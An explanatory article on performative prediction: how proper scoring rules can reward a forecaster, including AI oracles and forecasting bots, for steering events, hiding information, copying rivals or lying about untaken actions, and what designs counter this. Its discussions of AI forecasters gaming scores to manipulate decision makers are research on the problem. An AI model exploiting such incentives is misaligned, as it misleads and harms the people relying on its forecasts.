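A forecaster who knows that the bridge has a 90% chance, and whose only rival believes the chance is 50%, can expect to score 0.368. If it explains its reasons and convinces the rival, it scores zero. This also weakens the protection against steering, because the cancellation depends on rivals learning what has changed, and the score gives each forecaster a reason to hide that from them.

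Sempere and Lawsen looked for signs of this on real platforms and report that most forecasts on Good Judgment Open have blank comments. The ten highest-ranked forecasters on Metaculus had commented on between 0.7% and 60% of questions, with a median of 9%. One of the ten reported commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with prize money, after realising that it was better not to share. These findings fit the theory but don't prove much, since writing comments takes time and Sempere and Lawsen had no comparison with a platform that lacks the incentive.

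A forecaster could also spread false information. The closest case Sempere and Lawsen found comes from the betting site PredictIt. In 2017 an apparently fake pollster published a survey showing the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. The price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before closing at 70. The pollster denied wanting to move the market, and a political scientist who investigated thought the main motive was trolling.

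Such behaviour also threatens the proof that honesty is best. In a later paper, *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms*, Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014) state that they designed their betting pool for people whose beliefs don't respond to what others do. If rivals learn from a forecaster's report, the forecaster may gain by misleading them, as Ban's expert with two clues did.

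Organisers can reward sharing information separately. Metaculus awards medals for comments that other users vote for, and requires bots in its AI tournaments to post their reasoning with each forecast. Sempere and Lawsen suggest paying a group according to the accuracy of its joint forecasts, so its members gain by helping one another. But a score based on the group's plain accuracy would again give forecasters an incentive to make the world more predictable, now as a group.

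### Copying the crowd

A forecaster who knows nothing about a question can earn points by copying the others. Sempere and Lawsen prove that, under a relative Brier score, a forecaster who reports the average of everyone's forecasts scores at least as well as the average forecaster, whatever the outcome. The copier's gain equals the variance of the forecasts.

The Peer score has the same weakness. Suppose the three forecasts for the bridge are 50%, 80% and 90%. The geometric mean of the probabilities is 71.1% for opening on time and 21.5% for opening late. Scaling these up so that they add to 100% gives 76.8% and 23.2%. A fourth person who reports 76.8% gets 7.6 Peer points whether the bridge opens on time or late, and these points come from the three people who did the work.

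Copying also makes the crowd slower to react. Sempere and Lawsen note that people who copy the average on many questions seldom update their forecasts, so old forecasts reduce the effect of new ones on the average. If something changes the event in the meantime, a forecaster who knows about it is scored against outdated forecasts, which is when influencing the event is rewarded.

Metaculus' main defence is to hide the community's combined forecast at the start of many tournament questions. In its first AI tournament, in 2024, Metaculus opened each question for 24 hours, hid the community forecast throughout, and counted only each forecaster's final forecast. In spring 2026 it hid the professional forecasters' predictions from the bots.

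Hiding forecasts protects honest work, but it also removes one way for rivals to notice that somebody knows more than they do. If only the forecast at a single moment counts, rivals can't respond when someone interferes with the event after that moment, even if the interference is public.

### Prizes for the highest score

Few competitions pay forecasters in proportion to their scores. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues explain in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) that one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and is cheaper to administer. But a prize for the best score changes what a forecaster should report.

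In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, so it thinks it has a 20% chance of winning. If it reports 91% instead, it wins whenever the event happens, which raises that chance to 80%. *Probability elicitation, scoring rules, and competition among forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) had already shown that a forecaster who cares about beating a rival should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no competition can make honesty strictly best if it picks its winner without using chance.

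The winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games told the organisers that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five, which won prizes.

Forecasters gain less from distorting their forecasts as the number of questions grows. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament in which a perfectly informed forecaster faced 30 other players on five questions, with prizes for the top three. The forecaster won a prize 13.5% of the time when it forecast honestly and 17.3% of the time when it distorted its forecasts on two of the questions. With more than about ten questions, distorting a single forecast helped much less.

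Witkowski and colleagues restore honesty with a lottery based on Kilgour and Gerchak's rule. With n forecasters and a proper score R between 0 and 1, forecaster i wins the prize with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (Rᵢ − average R of its rivals)

The first forecaster in the example, which believes the probability is 80%, now has a 50.5% chance of winning if it reports 80% and a 49.9% chance if it reports 91%. Because the odds depend only on a zero-sum score, changes in predictability that all forecasters know about still cancel out.

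When a contest gives forecasters reason to be honest, luck almost entirely decides who wins. For one event and two forecasters, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other method that encourages honesty picks the more accurate forecaster more often. With many events, the organiser can hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning the prize then approaches certainty as the number of events grows, but honesty is only sure to be the best strategy if forecasters think that the outcome of one event reveals nothing about the others.

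### AI tournaments in 2026

Metaculus uses Peer scores to rank entrants in its main AI forecasting tournaments. These seasonal tournaments start every January, May and September, and each has 300 to 500 questions and about $50,000 in prizes. In the spring 2026 season, 173 bots answered questions such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus ranked them by the sum of their Peer scores at a single set moment on each of 297 questions. It also runs a continuous leaderboard of AI models based on differences in log score between pairs of forecasters. ForecastBench instead uses a Brier score adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, according to Epoch AI.

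Entrants can hardly change how many cars Tesla delivers, so these tournaments don't test whether Peer scores discourage steering. They do suggest that rivals with similar knowledge are becoming easier to find. More than 60 of the spring bots were Metaculus' own, which share a standard prompt and differ mainly in the underlying model. The best bots have also nearly caught up with professional forecasters. On 99 shared questions, a team of top bots scored 1.25 points per question below a team of ten professionals. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

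Since March 2024, tournament prizes on Metaculus have been proportional to the square of a forecaster's total Peer score, with nothing for a negative total. The platform squares the total to encourage people to answer every question and answer early, but this also rewards risk. A guaranteed total of 100 points gives a square of 10,000, while an even chance of 50 or 150 points gives an average square of 12,500.

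Metaculus describes the method as essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions. The results of the spring winner, GreeneiBot2, support this. It averaged 18.9 points over 288 questions, and the published margin of error implies that its score on a single question typically varied by about 32 points. Luck would therefore add about 1% to the expected square of its total score over 288 such questions, but more than 50% over five.

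## Subtracting the outcome's unpredictability from the score

Rival forecasters protect against steering only if they find out what a forecaster has done. A decision maker with only one forecaster can change the scoring formula instead. One approach reshapes the score but keeps it proper, so that even a small lie loses the forecaster more points than moving the event gains. Another estimates how unpredictable the outcomes were and subtracts that part from the penalty, which leaves only the forecaster's own error.

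### Reshaping a proper score

Suppose that publishing a forecast p gives an event the true probability f(p). A forecaster that maximises its expected score will choose the report at which a slightly higher or lower one no longer helps. Oesterheld and colleagues derive the general condition. For a yes-or-no event, unless the best report is 0% or 100%, it is

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p)

The left side is the forecast's error. On the right, f′(p) is the forecast's influence, or how many points the true probability moves when the forecast moves by one point. G is the curve of best attainable scores. Its slope G′ measures how much the forecaster gains by changing the event's probability, and its curvature G″ measures how much score the forecaster loses by lying slightly. The decision maker can choose G but not f.

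For the Brier score, the ratio G′/G″ is p − 0.5, so the error can be large when the forecast is extreme. For example, if an event's only fixed point is 51% and its true probability moves half as far as the forecast does, the best report under the Brier score is 100%, which raises the true probability to only 75.5%. The error is smaller under the log score, where the best report is about 65.5% and the true probability is about 58%.

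Oesterheld and colleagues also used the Brier score in their simulations with five outcomes. The average error across 948 cases was 0.10, but in a quarter of them it was at least 0.138. They had dropped another 52 cases because the calculation took more than two minutes. The best report was on average 0.152 away from the fixed point. The error correlated more strongly with how uneven the fixed point was (0.41) than with how strongly the forecast influenced the outcome (0.31). The simulated responses to the forecasts don't represent any real audience, so the figures show that sizeable errors are common in theory, not how large they would be in practice.

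To make the error small everywhere, the decision maker needs a curve whose slope is always small compared with its curvature. An exponential curve has this property. With G(p) = e^(Kp)/K, the forecaster receives

e^(Kp) × (1/K + 1 − p) if the event happens, and e^(Kp) × (1/K − p) if it does not

The ratio G′/G″ is then 1/K at every probability, and the error is the influence divided by K. A decision maker who knows an upper limit on the influence can choose K to make the error as small as they like. In the bank-run example with K = 50, the newspaper's forecaster reports 92.7% when the true chance is 91.6%. Under the log score, it reports about 97% when the true chance is about 94%.

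The forecast is now nearly accurate, but the bank still probably fails. The exponential curve keeps rising from 0% to 100%, so the forecaster prefers the highest fixed point. If the newspaper applies the same rule to the probability that the bank survives, the preference reverses, and the forecaster reports an 8.9% chance of a run when the true chance is 9.6%. A decision maker who knows in advance which outcome is worse could exploit this, but the forecaster would still have a reason to push events in one direction.

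The rule also penalizes lies far more at some probabilities than at others. With K = 50, a small lie lowers the expected score about 485 million times as much when the true chance is 90% as when it is 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that nobody could sensibly pay a human forecaster millions of dollars near one probability and a few cents near another. They also warn that an AI model trained with such a score might forecast much worse where the penalties are small.

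They prove that every proper score with this guarantee has the same problem to some degree. For a given limit on influence, the variation in stakes must grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. Their formula requires only mild variation for modest accuracy. If the true probability moves at most one point for each point the forecast moves, keeping errors below one percentage point requires the penalty for a small lie to vary at least sevenfold between forecasts of 25% and 75%. Keeping errors below a tenth of a point requires it to vary by a factor of more than 10²⁰. Stakes under the exponential rule vary far more than the minimum, so a gentler rule may exist for modest accuracy targets.

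With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. The possible forecasts for three outcomes form a triangle, and G is a curved surface above it with contour lines like those of a hill. A forecaster can shift its report sideways along a contour while the true distribution responds by moving uphill. The expected score of any one report is a flat plane that touches the surface at that report and is level along the contour there. The sideways misreport therefore barely lowers the expected score, and the uphill response raises it. With two outcomes, forecasts lie along a line, so there is no sideways direction. The unavoidable error that Oesterheld and colleagues prove for three or more outcomes is small, about 0.013 times the influence when the influence is weak, so their theorem doesn't rule out useful accuracy.

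### A salary and an audit

Another way to deter lying is to punish it separately. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) considers forecasters whose clients can audit them, as when investigators subpoena a financial institution's documents. The event has probability q before the forecast. In one model, the probability then moves towards the forecast. In another, an extreme forecast pulls it back towards 50%, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory seems certain. The chance of failing an audit grows with the distance between the forecast and q, and a forecaster who fails loses an amount c.

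Chan proves that adding an audit to a strictly proper score doesn't make q the best report, however large the fine c, unless q is 50% or the event is certain. As with the Brier penalty near a fixed point, the expected fine for a small enough lie is less than the gain from moving the event's probability. Suppose q is 70%, the probability moves halfway to the forecast, and the chance of failing an audit is the squared difference between the report and q. Under the Brier score, the best report is then 80% if c is 1, 71% if c is 10 and 70.1% if c is 100.

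Chan solves this by dropping the accuracy score. The forecaster receives a fixed payment and risks only the audit cost, so reporting q is best. This removes the incentive to reduce entropy, because pay no longer depends on the outcome.

However, the audit compares the forecast with the probability before anyone read it. If publication moves the probability towards the forecast, an honest report of q leaves it unchanged and stays correct. If an extreme forecast instead pulls the probability towards 50%, publishing an honest 90% lowers it to about 64%, and the forecaster still receives full pay for a figure that is now wrong. Chan also acknowledges that the audit requires some knowledge of the true probability, and that it is unclear how to impose such a cost on an algorithm.

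### Measuring the error from repeated outcomes

A decision maker who doesn't know the true probability can still estimate it from what happens. Boeken and colleagues, in their paper for the 2025 machine learning conference NeurIPS, use this to score a forecaster on its error alone. Suppose a forecaster gives one forecast p for n comparable bridges, and a fraction m of them open on time. The penalty is

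(m − p)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1)

and the score is this number with its sign reversed. The first term compares the forecast with the observed frequency. Luck alone will usually make the two differ, even if the forecast is perfect, and the second term estimates how much of the difference is luck.

The correction is exact on average. If each bridge independently has a true chance q of opening on time, then

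average of (m − p)² = (q − p)² + q(1 − q)/n

average of m(1 − m) = q(1 − q) × (n − 1)/n

Dividing the second line by n − 1 gives q(1 − q)/n, which is the luck term in the first line. Subtracting it from the first line removes the entropy and leaves the squared error (q − p)², which is the divergence for the Brier score.

With two bridges, the penalty simplifies to the product of the two errors, (y₁ − p)(y₂ − p), where y is 1 if a bridge opens on time and 0 if it opens late. An honest forecaster's errors average zero on each bridge, and since the bridges are independent, the product averages zero too. With more bridges, the penalty is the average of this product over all pairs.

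| Outcome for two bridges | Score for a forecast of 50% | Score for a forecast of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Both on time | −0.25 | −0.01 |
| One on time, one late | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Both late | −0.25 | −0.81 |
| Expected score if the forecast is correct | 0 | 0 |
| Expected plain Brier score if the forecast is correct | −0.25 | −0.09 |

Honest forecasts of 50% and 90% therefore earn the same score on average. A forecaster who helps the builders of both bridges raise each bridge's chance from 50% to 90% gains 0.16 per bridge under the plain Brier score and nothing under this one. Misreporting by ten points still lowers the average score by 0.01 in either case.

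The subtraction works even when the forecaster's influence is secret, because the observed frequency changes with the true probability, while a fixed baseline or an uninformed rival's forecast stays the same. The decision maker doesn't have to keep updating a baseline, since it comes from the outcomes.

The design needs at least two outcomes because, with only one, the expected score of any fixed report is linear in q, while the squared error is quadratic. A second outcome makes a quadratic term possible. The log score has no exact correction of this kind for a similar reason. The expected value of any formula based on n yes-or-no outcomes is a polynomial in q, and the log score's divergence is not a polynomial. For continuous quantities such as temperatures, Boeken and colleagues give an exact correction for the energy score, which is based on distances between outcomes and random draws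 from the forecast.

Without the correction, part of the problem would remain. A decision maker who treated the observed frequency as the truth would use (m − p)² as the penalty, which on average still contains 1/n of the entropy. With ten bridges, a forecaster would then gain 0.016 on average by raising the chance from 50% to 90%.

Boeken and colleagues tested the formula on synthetic data in which an event has a 50% chance under one condition and a 25% chance under another, and the forecasts affect which condition occurs. They compared correct forecasts with forecasts of 70% and 45%, which are 20 points too high, a squared error of 0.04. They generated 10,000 datasets at each of 11 sample sizes, from 2 outcomes to 46. The corrected estimate was unbiased, while the uncorrected one was biased in small samples and improved as the samples grew. This confirms the algebra, but the test did not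 include people or trained models responding to the score.

The paper also gives a simpler version of the example, in which a forecaster can bring about the more predictable condition by falsely reporting 40% for both. The false report earns −0.21 under the plain Brier score, which beats the honest report's −0.25, but under the corrected score it earns −0.0225, which is worse than the honest report's 0.

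### Linked outcomes, noise and one-off events

The outcomes must be independent once the forecast is published. If two bridges depend on the same weather and always open on time or late together, the product of their errors is the squared error on one of them. The corrected score then becomes the Brier score, which fully restores the forecaster's reward for making the outcomes more predictable.

A forecaster that can interfere with individual bridges could also exploit the correction. If it arranges for exactly one bridge in every pair to open late and forecasts 50%, it scores 0.25, while an honest forecaster of independent bridges has an expected score of zero. The gain is smaller in larger groups. If the forecaster arranges for exactly ten bridges in a group of 20 to open on time, the same forecast scores about 0.013.

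The scores are also noisy. Boeken and colleagues prove that the noise doesn't change the best report for a forecaster who cares only about its expected score, whatever the sample size. But it does make good forecasters harder to tell from bad ones. If the true chance is 50%, a correct forecast for two bridges scores either 0.25 or −0.25, and it takes about 36 bridges to reduce the typical noise to 0.01, the penalty for a ten-point error.

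For an honest forecaster, the typical size of the noise is

q(1 − q) × √(2 / [n(n − 1)])

The variance of the score is proportional to the Brier entropy, so it falls as events become more predictable. With two bridges, it is 0.25 for a 50% chance and 0.09 for a 90% chance. A forecaster who dislikes risk would therefore still have some reason to make events more predictable.

Removing the entropy also removes the reward for knowing about differences that the decision maker hasn't recorded. Suppose again that a coin toss decides which crew builds each bridge, and so whether the bridge has a 90% or 10% chance of opening on time. A forecaster who hasn't seen the tosses can report 50% for every bridge and expect a score of zero, because half of all the bridges open on time. One who has seen them and reports 90% or 10% can't expect a higher score. The decision maker can reward the better-informed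 forecaster only by recording which crew built each bridge and scoring the two groups separately, which lowers the expected score for reporting 50% by 0.16.

Each recorded condition needs at least two observed outcomes, all following the same forecast. This excludes a particular election or war and, in practice, any condition so rare that it occurs only once. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2026), slides for an April 2026 talk, keeps the same estimator and lists the need to estimate the divergence as the method's downside.

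For one-off events, *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) suggests instead scoring an adviser on something the advice can't change. This could be a substitute measure fixed before the report, or the result of a decision that the decision maker took before reading it. An ordinary proper score then rewards honesty. But this only rules out influence through the report, so an adviser who can change the outcome by other means would still gain by making it more predictable.

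### Indifference between good and bad outcomes

The corrected score gives every correct forecast the same expected score. If a newspaper covered many similar but unconnected banks and the public reacted to each as in the bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all have an expected score of zero. The score would give the forecaster no reason either to cause runs or to avoid causing them. Boeken and colleagues warn that even a correct forecast can lead its readers to act harmfully.

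The score also gives no guarantee when no correct forecast exists. In the intensive care example, the forecaster still does best by reporting 70%, just as it does against a hidden, informed rival.

If the score doesn't determine which fixed point the forecaster reaches, the training procedure may. Ordinary training holds the outcome fixed while it adjusts the forecast, and the fixed point it settles on can depend on the starting forecast. In the simplest version, each new forecast equals the true chance of the event given the previous forecast. In the bank-run example, a forecaster that starts at 55% moves down to 10%, and one that starts at 65% moves up to 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues think such a system would probably be safer than one that maximises its score, because it would not choose between fixed points in pursuit of a goal.

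That protection depends on the training method. A developer might instead have the system try many forecasts, record each one's score, and keep the best. Oesterheld and colleagues note that this kind of learning leads back to the forecast with the highest score, including any gain from steering the outcome. Under the corrected score, the same search would find no difference between the three fixed points, so noise in the recorded scores could determine whether the forecaster settles on 10% or 90%.

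## Asking for one forecast per possible action

The designs so far change what the forecaster earns, but a decision maker can also change the question. In the intensive care example, no single forecast of a patient's risk of dying could be correct, because the forecast determined whether the patient got extra care. The hospital could instead ask for two numbers, the risk with extra care and the risk without it. The correct answers are 20% and 90%, regardless of what the hospital then does.

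A conditional forecast is a set of forecasts, one for each action the decision maker might take. Boeken and colleagues give the example of the UN's climate panel, which projects future global temperatures under several scenarios for air pollution. The decision maker also needs a decision rule, a procedure for choosing an action based on the forecasts. The hospital's rule might be to give extra care whenever the forecast risk is lower with extra care than without it.

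### When the action accounts for all of the forecast's influence

Conditioning on the action works because a forecast usually affects the outcome by changing what its readers do. If their action is held fixed, the forecast can't affect the outcome in this way. Boeken and colleagues call an outcome forecast-invariant, given the action, if its probability under each action doesn't depend on the forecaster's report.

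They also prove when a decision maker can count on this, knowing only a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and connect the forecast, the action and the outcome. The decision maker can be certain that a correct conditional forecast exists only if the action blocks every path of influence between forecast and outcome. It does so when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, and nothing unrecorded influences both the action and the outcome. If a path stays open, readers might respond in a way that makes every possible conditional forecast wrong. Even then, a correct forecast may exist in a particular case, as the three fixed points in the bank-run example show.

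The requirement about unrecorded influences is easy to overlook. Suppose half of the patients are frail, which the doctors can see but the forecaster can't. With extra care, 30% of frail patients and 10% of the others die. If an alarming forecast leads the doctors to give everyone extra care, 20% of treated patients die, but if a milder forecast leads them to treat only the frail, 30% do. The forecast affects patients only through the doctors' choices, yet it changes the death rate among treated patients by changing which patients are treated. The hospital could solve this by recording frailty and asking for separate forecasts for frail patients and the rest. Boeken and colleagues show that their theorem still holds when forecasts account for recorded facts like this.

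When the outcome is forecast-invariant, exactly one conditional forecast is correct, so the forecaster can't choose among several self-fulfilling answers. Subtracting the entropy from the score still allowed that choice.

The newspaper in the bank-run example would gain little from conditioning its forecast on what savers do. The forecast affects the outcome through the choices of thousands of savers, and once we know how many of them withdraw their money, there is hardly anything left to predict.

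### An epidemic that no single forecast can get right

Boeken and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a simplified Covid-19 epidemic. There are many infections unless policy makers impose social distancing, which they do if the forecast probability of many infections is above 50%. A forecast above 50% lowers the true probability to 0%, while a forecast of 50% or less leaves it at 100%. Every possible forecast is therefore wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

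Now suppose the policy makers ask for one forecast with distancing and one without, and choose the action with the lower forecast. The correct answers are 0% with distancing and 100% without. The policy makers impose distancing, infections stay low, and the forecast for distancing is right.

Forecasters can sometimes avoid the problem without conditioning by forecasting only a short way ahead. Boeken and colleagues mention a study of Covid-19 forecasts in Germany and Poland that used short horizons because new health measures would hardly affect infections within that time.

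One special case is to ask what will happen if nobody reads the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose hiding a small, random share of an AI system's answers and scoring only those, so that the system can't raise its score by influencing readers. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that reading such an answer makes its premise false, so the answer describes the wrong situation if the outcome depends on what the reader believes.

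### The forecaster can choose which forecast gets tested

The decision maker takes only one action, so only one forecast can be compared with an outcome. A forecaster that wants a high score therefore wants the decision maker to take the action whose result is easiest to predict. It can cause this by lying about the other actions.

Othman and Sandholm showed this in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) with an example that Hudson retells. Action 1 has a 50% chance of leading to the good outcome, and action 2 has a 25% chance. The actions could be hiring one of two contractors to build a bridge, with the good outcome being that it opens on time. The decision maker picks the action with the higher forecast probability of the good outcome and grades that forecast with the log score.

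An honest forecaster reports 50% for action 1 and 25% for action 2. The decision maker takes action 1, and the forecaster's expected score is −0.693. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for action 1, the decision maker takes action 2, and the forecaster's expected score is −0.562. The false report raises the forecaster's expected score by 0.131 and halves the chance of the good outcome.

Nobody can catch this lie by checking results. If the same choice came up many times, action 2 would succeed a quarter of the time, exactly as forecast. The lie needn't be large, since any forecast below 25% for action 1 has the same effect.

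Being too optimistic about the worse action is riskier, because the decision maker then takes that action and the false forecast is scored against the outcome. A forecaster who reported 51% for action 2 would expect a score of −0.703, which is worse than the expected score for an honest report. The forecaster's incentive here is to be too pessimistic about actions that the decision maker will then avoid.

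Whether the forecaster gains by lying depends on which action's outcome is more predictable. In each row of this table, action 1 is better for the decision maker.

| Chance of good outcome, action 1 | Chance of good outcome, action 2 | Log score if honest (action 1 taken) | Log score after a false low forecast for action 1 (action 2 taken) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | −0.693 | −0.562 |
| 60% | 30% | −0.673 | −0.611 |
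| 90% | 50% | −0.325 | −0.693 |
| 90% | 5% | −0.325 | −0.199 |

In the third row, the better action is also the more predictable one, so the forecaster has no reason to lie. In the last row, the forecaster does best by steering the decision maker away from an action that will probably succeed and towards one that will almost certainly fail.

The intensive care example has the same problem. Correct forecasts now exist, but if the forecaster reports them honestly, the hospital gives extra care and the forecaster's expected Brier score is −0.16. If it falsely reports that 95% of patients die with extra care, the hospital withholds it and the expected score is −0.09. Nine in ten of these patients then die, which matches the forecast for patients without extra care.

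Boeken and colleagues describe a similar case involving road traffic. If traffic on Route A is hard to predict, a forecaster can announce a terrible jam there and send all the drivers to Route B, where its forecasts are accurate. No one finds out whether Route A would have been jammed.

### The impossibility theorem

Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule is quasi-strictly proper when combined with the max decision rule, which always takes the action whose forecast the decision maker likes best. A scoring rule is quasi-strictly proper if, together with the decision rule, it guarantees that the decision maker takes the action that is actually best and gets an honest forecast for it, and gives the forecaster no reason to lie about the other actions. The forecasts for those other actions may still be false.

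A scoring rule is symmetric if swapping the labels of the outcomes doesn't change the score. For example, a forecast that gives 80% to the outcome that happens earns the same score whether the bridge is on time or late. The log and Brier scores are both symmetric.

When there are two outcomes, the theorem follows from the shape of G, the curve of best attainable expected scores. Getting an honest forecast for the chosen action requires a strictly proper score. If that score is also symmetric, G is lowest at 50%. Under any such score, an honest forecast therefore has a lower expected score for an action with a 50% chance of a given outcome than for one with a 25% chance.

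Making the score depend on the forecasts for the other actions doesn't solve the problem. Boeken and colleagues generalise another result of Othman and Sandholm. They find that, when the decision maker takes the action that looks best, a proper score can depend on these forecasts only through the action they lead to. No score can then reward true forecasts strictly more than false ones for actions not taken, because nothing the decision maker observes depends on whether those forecasts were true.

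Whether the score is symmetric matters because an asymmetric score can make the forecaster prefer the better action. The exponential score, for example, gives a higher average reward the likelier the good outcome is, so the forecaster would want the decision maker to take the action with the 50% chance. But the decision maker must first rank the outcomes and build that ranking into the score. This is easy when a bridge is either on time or late, but much harder when a decision has many kinds of consequences, and Hudson calls it a famously difficult part of aligning AI with human values. A symmetric score measures only accuracy, so it doesn't need a ranking.

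The theorem also assumes that the decision maker never chooses at random and sees only the result of the action taken. In 2026, *Beyond Self-Resolution* still said that ordinary scoring fails in this situation, because the advice determines which outcome anyone observes. Known workarounds include choosing partly at random, paying the forecaster according to how good the outcome is, and having several forecasters compete.

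### Other ways of deciding

Some decision makers don't simply take the action with the best forecast. In 2025 Boeken and colleagues proved a broader result that covers them and doesn't assume a symmetric score. They assume that the outcome is forecast-invariant and consider both fixed decision rules and random ones that give every action some chance. No ordinary proper score works for all the rules of either kind. For some rules, the forecaster does best by giving a false forecast even for the action taken. The result requires only that some false forecast of an easy question score higher than an honest forecast of a harder one, as happens with both the log and Brier scores.

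Their example uses such a rule, and in it falsely reporting 40% for both actions beats honesty under the Brier score. The true chances are again 50% for action 1 and 25% for action 2. The decision maker takes action 1 unless the forecast for action 1 is 40% or lower and the forecast for action 2 is 40% or higher. The false report therefore leads the decision maker to take action 2, whose forecast is 15 points too high.

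Adding a little randomness to the decision doesn't fix this. If the decision maker follows the rule two-thirds of the time and otherwise tosses a coin, the honest forecaster expects a score of −0.240, while the one reporting 40% twice expects −0.218. The random choices test both forecasts, but too rarely to outweigh the gain from moving the decision to the action that is easier to predict.

The rule in this example is plausible. A client who is used to one contractor might well switch only if the forecast is poor for that contractor and decent for its rival. The max rule at least ensures that the forecast for the action taken is true, since the forecaster can steer the decision without lying about that action, but other decision rules may not ensure this.

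### Actions described too loosely

A conditional forecast removes the forecast's influence only if the description of each action covers everything the reader might change in response. Hudson imagines a professor who asks how much they would enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant but doesn't say what they would order. The forecaster can lead the professor to order something cheap by predicting that they won't enjoy the meal.

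Suppose that, at one restaurant, the professor orders the special if the forecast chance of enjoying lunch is at least 50%, and a plain sandwich otherwise. They have a 50% chance of enjoying the special and a 10% chance of enjoying the sandwich. Forecasts of 50% and 10% would therefore both be accurate. The first has an expected log score of −0.693 and the second −0.325, so the forecaster predicts 10% and the professor orders the sandwich. Specifying the restaurant doesn't prevent this, because the forecast can still affect the outcome through the choice of dish.

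The same thing happens if the professor asks only about "a burger" or "pizza". The forecaster can use its predictions to steer the professor towards a chain restaurant, where every burger is much the same, so the professor's rating is easy to predict. The forecaster has less room to do this if the professor names the restaurant, and even less if the professor also names the dish.

Describing the actions in more detail requires more forecasts, however. With ten restaurants and 20 dishes at each, the professor needs 200 forecasts. A project with 20 yes-or-no decisions has more than a million possible combinations. Searching through them step by step would reduce the number of forecasts needed, but early forecasts could then influence later ones. Competing forecasters can avoid this problem.

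### Influence that bypasses the action

People other than the decision maker may also read the forecasts. Heitzig describes a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will see the answer. She could ask for one forecast per strategy, but a pessimistic forecast for the strategy she chooses could still scare off the investors and so come true.

The founder could keep the forecasts to herself or ask for forecasts that also depend on what the investors do. Boeken and colleagues allow the condition to combine several people's actions in this way. But whoever asks has to know whose reactions matter and be able to observe them. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice.

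Conditioning also doesn't stop a forecaster from acting on the event itself, for example by secretly helping whichever contractor the client hires. A forecaster that can interfere has another reason to influence the client's choice, since it will prefer the contractor whose work it can most easily help or sabotage.

### Many forecasts and few tests

Even without manipulation, a decision maker who asks for 200 forecasts and takes one action learns nothing about the accuracy of the other 199. A forecaster's good record on the actions people usually take is weak evidence that it will be accurate about actions they have never tried, and those are often the ones for which they most need a forecast. The forecaster also has little reason to work hard on forecasts for actions it expects the decision maker to reject.

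This matters most when someone wants to use the forecasts for actions that are not taken. Hudson gives the example of an AI system that proposes several actions and learns from the predicted results of each, even though only one can be carried out. If the predictions favour actions whose results are easy to predict, the system will learn to propose those actions instead of the ones its developers want.

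Subtracting the entropy from the score would remove the reward for steering the client towards the more predictable action, because an honest forecast for either contractor would earn zero on average. But a forecaster that falsely reported 20% for the better contractor, leading the client to hire the other one, would also earn zero on average if its forecast for the other one was honest. It would therefore have no reason to tell the truth about the contractor the client didn't hire.

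Finally, the decision maker has to compare the forecasts. This is simple when each is a single probability, but real decisions affect many things. If an outcome has 20 features that may or may not occur, a full forecast for one action assigns probabilities to over a million combinations. Nobody can read and compare two such forecasts, so people have to rely on summaries. A forecaster that wants a particular action chosen could then fill the summary with true details that make that action look good.

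Some people see an advantage in letting a person compare whole distributions, because nobody then has to write a formula for how good every outcome is. But people are probably better at judging a single result that has already happened than at weighing a huge range of possible ones.

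## Randomising the action or paying for its result

A client with only one forecaster can still remove the forecaster's reason to talk down the better contractor. The client can hire the contractor with the worse forecast some of the time, at random, and adjust the score to account for this. Alternatively, it can pay the forecaster according to how well the bridge turns out.

### Weighting the score by the action's chance

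In 2011, Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, proposed that the decision maker give every action some chance, draw one at random, and divide the forecaster's score by the chance of the action drawn. Write dₐ for the chance of action a, and S(pₐ, qₐ) for the expected score of the forecast for that action. The forecaster's overall expected score is then

Σ dₐ × S(pₐ, qₐ) / dₐ = Σ S(pₐ, qₐ)

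The decision maker rarely tries an unlikely action, but when it does, the forecaster's score counts for proportionally more, so the action's probability cancels out. On average, the forecaster earns the sum of its scores for all the actions, as if every one had been tried. The forecaster can't raise this sum by changing which action is likely, so it does best to report honestly on each.

In the contractor example, the better contractor has a 50% chance of finishing on time and the weaker one has a 25% chance. Suppose the client hires the contractor with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. The table gives the average log scores after the division.

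| | Honest forecasts (50% and 25%) | False forecast for the better contractor (20% and 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of hiring the better contractor | 90% | 10% |
| Average score if the client does | −0.770 | −9.163 |
| Chance of hiring the weaker contractor | 10% | 90% |
| Average score if the client does | −5.623 | −0.625 |
| Expected score | −1.255 | −1.479 |

The lie now lowers the forecaster's expected score by 0.223, whereas it raised the score by 0.131 when the client always followed the better forecast and used the plain log score. The new expected scores would be the same if the client split its choices 99% to 1%.

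Randomising the action does not make honesty the best strategy unless the score is also divided by the probability of the action taken. When the client followed a fixed rule two-thirds of the time and otherwise tossed a coin, falsely reporting 40% for both contractors still beat honesty under the Brier score. With the division, the honest report has the better expected score, at −0.438 compared with −0.470 for the false one.

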